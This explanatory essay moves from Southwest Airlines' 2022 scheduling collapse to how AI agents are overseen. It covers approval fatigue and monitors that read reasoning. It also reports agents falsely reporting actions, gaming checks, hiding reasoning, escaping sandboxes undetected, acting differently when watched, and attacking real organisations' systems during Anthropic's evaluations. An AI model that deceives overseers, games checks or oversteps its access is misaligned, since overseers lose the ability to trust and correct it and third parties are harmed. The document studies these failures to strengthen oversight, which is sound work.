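At Southwest Airlines, a similar mismatch grew until the company could no longer run its schedule. In December 2022, a severe winter storm hit Denver and Chicago Midway, the airline's two largest airports. Southwest had cancelled some flights in advance, as it usually did before large storms. But its chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told a Senate hearing that it had based its preparations on wrong estimates of how many planes it could deice (NY1, 2023).

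*Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023) explains how cancelled flights left the airline short of crews. Pilots and flight attendants generally work three-day sequences of flights across the country. If a crew can't leave Denver on Thursday, its later flights from other cities have no crew either. A quarter of the airline's flight crews were based at Denver or Chicago Midway.

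Southwest's software for reassigning crews kept working throughout. But staff could not record changes quickly enough, so the software didn't have the crews' current assignments and could not find people for the flights that needed them. The chief executive, Bob Jordan, later said the technology was "having to solve problems that were already in the past". When records are out of date, a plan can pass every feasibility check even if the assigned pilot is in another city.

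Much faster software would not have solved the problem. Suppose 300 crew changes happen each hour and staff can record 200. After ten hours, 1,000 changes are waiting, and a new one will take five hours to reach the software. If the software then assigns a crew to a flight that leaves in three hours, it may be using outdated information.

Murray (2023), in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, gives the pilots' view of these days. Casey Murray led the pilots' union, which was in dispute with management over who was to blame. He says the program for rearranging planes and passengers took little account of crews, and that a separate program for crews could contradict it. Other airlines used the same crew program during the storm without trouble. By Christmas, crews were spending hours on hold to tell schedulers where they were. On each day of the crisis, 1,000 to 2,500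 pilots travelled as passengers while flights elsewhere had no crew.

The company had also had a warning in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to a smaller breakdown in crew scheduling, with more than 2,200 cancelled flights. In December 2022 it cancelled about 16,700 flights, and the union put the cost at $820 million.

Southwest could have measured how long each change waited before someone entered it in the company's records. Once that delay was longer than the time left before the flights staff were trying to save, the company had good reason to stop relying on the software and move to a simpler schedule. After the crisis, the company strengthened a dashboard that warns staff when operations approach limits set in advance.

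On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel about two-thirds of its flights for the next three days to move crews and planes where it needed them. In the example above, if a smaller schedule reduced the number of changes to 100 an hour, staff could clear the 1,000 waiting changes in ten hours. The airline returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems. Murray objects that the cut was crude, because most of the cancelled flights had pilots assigned, and cancelling them separated more crews from their planes. Southwest might have been able to cancel fewer flights if it had acted earlier, while it still knew where most of its crews were.

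## Monitoring AI agents: attention, hidden reasoning and gamed checks

A Go program has to win and a delivery route has to reach every customer on time, but people usually give a general AI agent a much looser goal, such as "fix the failing tests" or "sort out my inbox". The overseer may not have decided what would count as success, and the agent may know or guess what the overseer is checking. Milestones, invariants and result checks are less reliable under these conditions, and they also depend on the overseer's attention.

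### People who approve every step

Many agents pause before a consequential action and ask a person for permission. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have all adopted some version of this. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask the user to confirm an action or hand back control so the user can change the action's details. But Perplexity and Anthropic named *approval fatigue* as a core weakness of the approach, where users get used to the requests and start approving them without reading them.

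Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request a month is dangerous. Over 20 working days, the user sees 4,000 requests. Reading each one for 30 seconds takes an hour and forty minutes a day, and 3,999 of those readings change nothing. A user who approves everything at a glance is right 99.975% of the time, so the habit is easy to fall into.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review decades of research on automation and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe several ways in which this happens:

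- People who supervise a system that rarely needs them lose track of what it is doing, and find it hard to switch from routine approval to careful analysis.
- People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, especially if they see the suggestion before forming their own view.
- People who no longer do a task themselves lose the skill they need to judge it.
- If developers train an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's approvals reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

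Bainbridge warned in 1983 about fading attention and skill, and Mitchell and colleagues add evidence from AI tools. In one study, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence varies in quality, and much of it comes from other kinds of automation or from people's own accounts. The training loop is a possibility that Mitchell and colleagues haven't measured.

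When a plan is opaque, it matters less if overseers lose the skill to judge individual steps, because nobody could judge them anyway. But a lapse in attention matters as much as it would with a plan they understood, because an overseer who has decided to stop at a loss of $10,000 still has to check the losses.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, several of which don't require anyone to understand the plan. Users could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. If they can't understand the plan, they could write down which results would make them stop it. Software could check whatever needs no judgement, and the agent could then present all the changes from a finished unit of work together. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and make sure the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from approving it. They could also track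 whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, although Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the measure.

Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. This estimate is precise enough to identify a reviewer who has stopped reading. It reveals little about how well the reviewer would catch errors nobody has thought of, since somebody has to invent the planted ones. But a false temperature reading would test whether the householder's servant is awake, even if nobody in the house understands refrigeration. Citigroup might also have learned from a planted alert, before its trader's mistake in 2022,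 that the team covering for absent colleagues would not act on alerts.

Nobody has tested the proposals together, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. But waiting for an incident before trying the proposals would be a mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents working faster than people can review, and notes that this can begin long before any failure gets through. A lack of failures so far may therefore not show that reviewers are keeping up.

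### Tasks finished in the wrong way

An agent can finish a task and still do things its user never wanted. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities for reports of agents that departed from what users expected. They excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. They found 6,623 failures and sorted them into 23 categories. The table lists some of these categories, each with a check that might catch such failures without anyone understanding the agent's plan. Mittal and colleagues did not test these checks.

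| What the agent does | Share of reported failures | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on after progress has stopped | 15.4% | A budget for time and money |
| Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% | An invariant, if someone can write the instruction as a rule |
| Departs from the approved plan | 11.5% | Comparing the trace with the plan, though this also flags improvements |
| Reports actions it never took | 10.3% | Comparing the report with the files |
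| Works on things outside the task | 7.5% | Limits on access |
| Takes a consequential action without asking | 4.2% | Blocking that kind of action until someone approves |
| Satisfies a check but misses its purpose | 1.9% | A second check that the agent isn't trying to satisfy |
| Keeps to a plan that events have overtaken | 0.5% | Testing whether the plan's preconditions still hold |

Some of these checks are very simple. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. A program could have checked the files without knowing why the agent was changing them.

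The percentages describe complaints, which turned out to be a poor guide to what people experience. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Asked for an example of a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. The researchers then showed each person short scenarios for five of the categories, and every category was recognised from experience by at least one person. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with the ranking in the survey.

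Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The more serious categories tended to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). For instance, asking for permission too often is a minor failure that the user can't miss, while bypassing a security control is serious and may happen where the user never looks.

Only 5 of 17 participants said they had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, and 4 said they had experienced one satisfying a check without doing the job. The true rates may well be higher, because participants could report only the failures they noticed. The same bias may help explain why people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did. With 14 to 17 ratings per category, the figures for any single failure are rough.

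Mittal and colleagues recommend that software organise an agent's actions by goal instead of listing them in order, and provide evidence such as screenshots so that users don't have to rely on the agent's own report. The evidence is more useful when nobody understands the plan, because the overseer would then have to rely on the agent to explain which goal each action serves.

### AI models as monitors

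A second AI model can read every line of a trace at any hour, without the boredom that affects human reviewers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

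Such a monitor can read several kinds of evidence:

- *Actions* include each tool call and its result. They show what the agent did, whatever it later reports, but often not why. An agent that copies a database may be making a backup or stealing the data.
- *Outputs*, such as a finished report or program, are quick to review, but they can omit how the agent produced them.
- *Written reasoning*, or *chain of thought*, is the text a model produces as it works through a problem. It may state the purpose of an action. It may also leave out the real purpose, or persuade the monitor that a harmful action is harmless.

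In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that monitors that could read an agent's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. More time to think helped weak models monitor strong agents, especially when the monitors could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers also helped.

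This text can help a weak monitor because intentions are often easier to recognise than good plans. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent writes, "The test only checks that the file exists, so an empty file will do." A monitor that could not repair the program itself can still understand that sentence.

An agent that makes an honest mistake won't admit it in its reasoning. If it wrongly believes that a novel plan will work, its reasoning will argue for the plan, and a weaker model monitoring it may have no better grounds for disagreeing than a person would. The monitor then has to rely on results or on narrow questions it can answer by itself, as the novice did in seeing that KataGo's ring of stones was in danger.

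*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends reading a model's chain of thought for signs of intent to misbehave. It also warns that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile.

Developers can make reasoning more visible by using a smaller model and having it reason at length. The OpenAI researchers found that such a model can match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and that it is easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power in total. For a plan that could do serious harm, the extra computing may be a small drawback compared with restricting the planner to plans people understand.

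### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over the content of their reasoning text, and treated this as reassuring. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AISI and others might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. By December, test results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) showed that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

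The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main measurements from AISI's tests:

| Measurement | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempted escapes from the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm, with a monitor that saw only actions | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

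An agent might settle a small detail in six minutes of unwritten thinking, but with 40 minutes it could make a whole decision. A monitor would then see the decision but not the considerations behind it.

For the second row, AISI told the models to try to escape and tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the total, so undetected escapes happened in about 0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

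Recent models are also better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when researchers instruct them to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons for the trend. As models get better at predicting text, they can solve harder problems without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give them more control over their reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that these are imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. This can result from ordinary improvements, without anyone intending it.

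Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. AISI found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI could count these runs only because the model wrote its suspicions down, so a lower figure for a future model would not necessarily mean that it had suspicions less often. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they learn that a monitor is reading it. A monitor that does well in tests may therefore do worse in ordinary use, or the other way round.

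AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Many long, unfamiliar plans probably take a lot of reasoning, but an agent may be able to work out more and more of their steps without writing anything down.

### Passing the check without doing the job

Suppose someone asks a planner to cool a room and judges the work by a thermometer. If the planner tries to cool the room and fails, the thermometer will show it. But if the planner puts the thermometer in a bucket of ice, the reading will be excellent, and a monitor that relies on it will report that the plan is on course.

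One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection described a real case of this kind, in which a company measured its agent by how quickly it resolved support tickets. The agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

Capable models do this too, even when it breaks explicit rules. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, all five frontier models cheated unprompted, either by going beyond the scope of their task or by doing something the rules prohibited. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Sometimes a model noted in its reasoning that an action was against the rules and then took it anyway, so a monitor that could read the reasoning had a good chance of noticing. AISI counted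 the cases with an automated monitor and regards its figures as lower bounds.

To see what gaming does to the value of a check, take one that a sound plan passes 90% of the time and an honest plan that is failing passes 10% of the time. As with milestones, passing it multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by nine. If the planner games the check in a share *g* of failing plans, and always passes when it does, a failing plan passes with probability

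*g* + 0.1(1 − *g*).

The table shows what passing is then worth for a few invented values of *g*.

| Failing plans in which the planner games the check | Passing multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| 1% | 8.3 |
| 10% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 1.6 |

At 50%, passing the check provides little information. An overseer who estimates *g* from how often a planner cheats across all its runs may underestimate it, because a planner may cheat more often when it can't succeed honestly.

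An overseer can recover some of the lost evidence with a second check that the planner doesn't know about or has no reason to satisfy. The support company, for instance, could phone a few customers. Farquhar and colleagues similarly judged their coding agents by a separate set of tests instead of the ones the agents had written. But if developers keep training a planner until it passes the second check, it may learn to satisfy that check too without achieving the check's purpose.

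### The diamond and the cameras

The most thorough discussion of misleading measurements is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of ARC. It introduced the guarded diamond example that ARC later used to explain mechanistic anomaly detection. In the original version, the AI system also chooses the plans that protect the vault. It predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan and picks one whose predicted images people like, because the plans themselves are too complicated for people to follow. But searching for good images does not favor a plan that keeps the diamond safe over one that lets a thief leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

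The system may use the fact that the diamond is gone to make its predictions. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train it to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

People can supply correct training answers only for cases they can judge themselves. In those cases, a system that reports the information it has gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe, so training can't distinguish the two. Their answers differ only when the cameras are wrong, which is when the answer matters most. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, but for each one they considered, they could describe a situation in which it might fail.

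An overseer can also try to make deception harder without drawing on the planner's knowledge. One way is to add independent sensors, such as a scale under the diamond and a guard at the vault door as well as a camera. If each has a 10% chance of an accidental false reading, and these errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong together is only 0.1%.

That calculation doesn't apply to a planner searching for plans that produce the right reading on every sensor at once. If all the readings pass through one computer, a single change to that computer could falsify them all. The sensors should therefore have separate connections and separate staff, and the planner should have no access to them. Even then, a clever planner might find a way to fake all three readings. But each additional sensor makes deception harder, and at some point protecting the diamond becomes easier than faking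 the readings.

Another way is to audit the vault at random times. If someone inspects the diamond at a fixed hour each week, a planner can arrange for everything to be in order at that hour. If there is instead a 10% chance of an inspection each day, and the planner can't predict which days, a fake has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of lasting 30 days without an inspection. Similarly, if an agent reports every night that it has backed up a database, someone could occasionally restore a randomly chosen backup and count the records.

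In the vault, the first inspection after a theft would come ten days later on average. Audits therefore can't prevent immediate, permanent harm, but they can limit harm that builds up slowly and discourage a planner that wants to avoid discovery. The inspector also has to check the right thing, since a householder's random temperature checks will never reveal a leak of refrigerant gas.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

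Four incidents at Anthropic in 2026 show how long a simple fault can go unnoticed when nobody checks for it. In each, a Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to find a piece of secret information, the "flag", on a fictional company's machine. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they gained access to real organisations' systems.

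Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents the company discovered. Anthropic added the fourth in an assessment published in September.

| Model | What happened | Who noticed something during the run | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered another organisation's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable | The model recognised that the task was impossible and tried to give up eight times | August, after a run in January |
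| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional one's | The model recognised that the company was real, but continued | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | The public package registry's security system removed the package after about an hour | 24 July |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | The model concluded that its target was real and stopped | 24 July |

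The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic started looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic identified all three the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything either. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an overseer had hours to intervene, but detection took months.

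A single invariant, that no machine in the exercise may connect to the internet, would have covered all four. Before each exercise, someone could have tried to open a public website from the test machine, which takes about a minute. During the exercise, a program could have raised an alarm at the first outside connection. Neither check requires understanding what the model is trying to do. Anthropic says that validating the network connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

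The January incident had another warning sign. The model's first attempt to abandon the task failed because of a fault in the testing software, and the model tried seven more times. An alert for a failed request to stop would have brought in a person before the run went further.

Anthropic also missed this incident in its first review. That review covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant ones, but it missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

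Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably, though a monitor should do well on incidents its designers already know about. Separate monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

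People made a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written. Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real, and when researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model usually carried on.

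One experiment suggests that a monitor is harder to persuade when it doesn't see the planner's reasoning. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the reasoning that preceded them. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, though they were only as capable as the model in the incident. An overseer could therefore run one monitor that reads the planner's reasoning and another that sees only the results of its actions, and investigate when they disagree.

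Specific questions can also help overseers get accurate answers. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, it answered every time that the permission did not.

These incidents fall somewhere between honest failure and a gamed check. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. But the flag was there only to measure how well a model could break into the fictional company, and the models pursued it in places where finding it would not have measured that.

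The internal research model's decision to stop is weak evidence that an overseer can rely on a planner to stop itself. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it backed down only about 5% of the time.

AISI also had an incident in 2026. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, and in a small number of runs they used it to act against real people, beyond anything their task required. Because the agents were meant to have internet access, an invariant for that test could not have banned all outside connections. It would have had to specify which systems the agents could contact. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls on internet access and started to monitor the tests as they ran.
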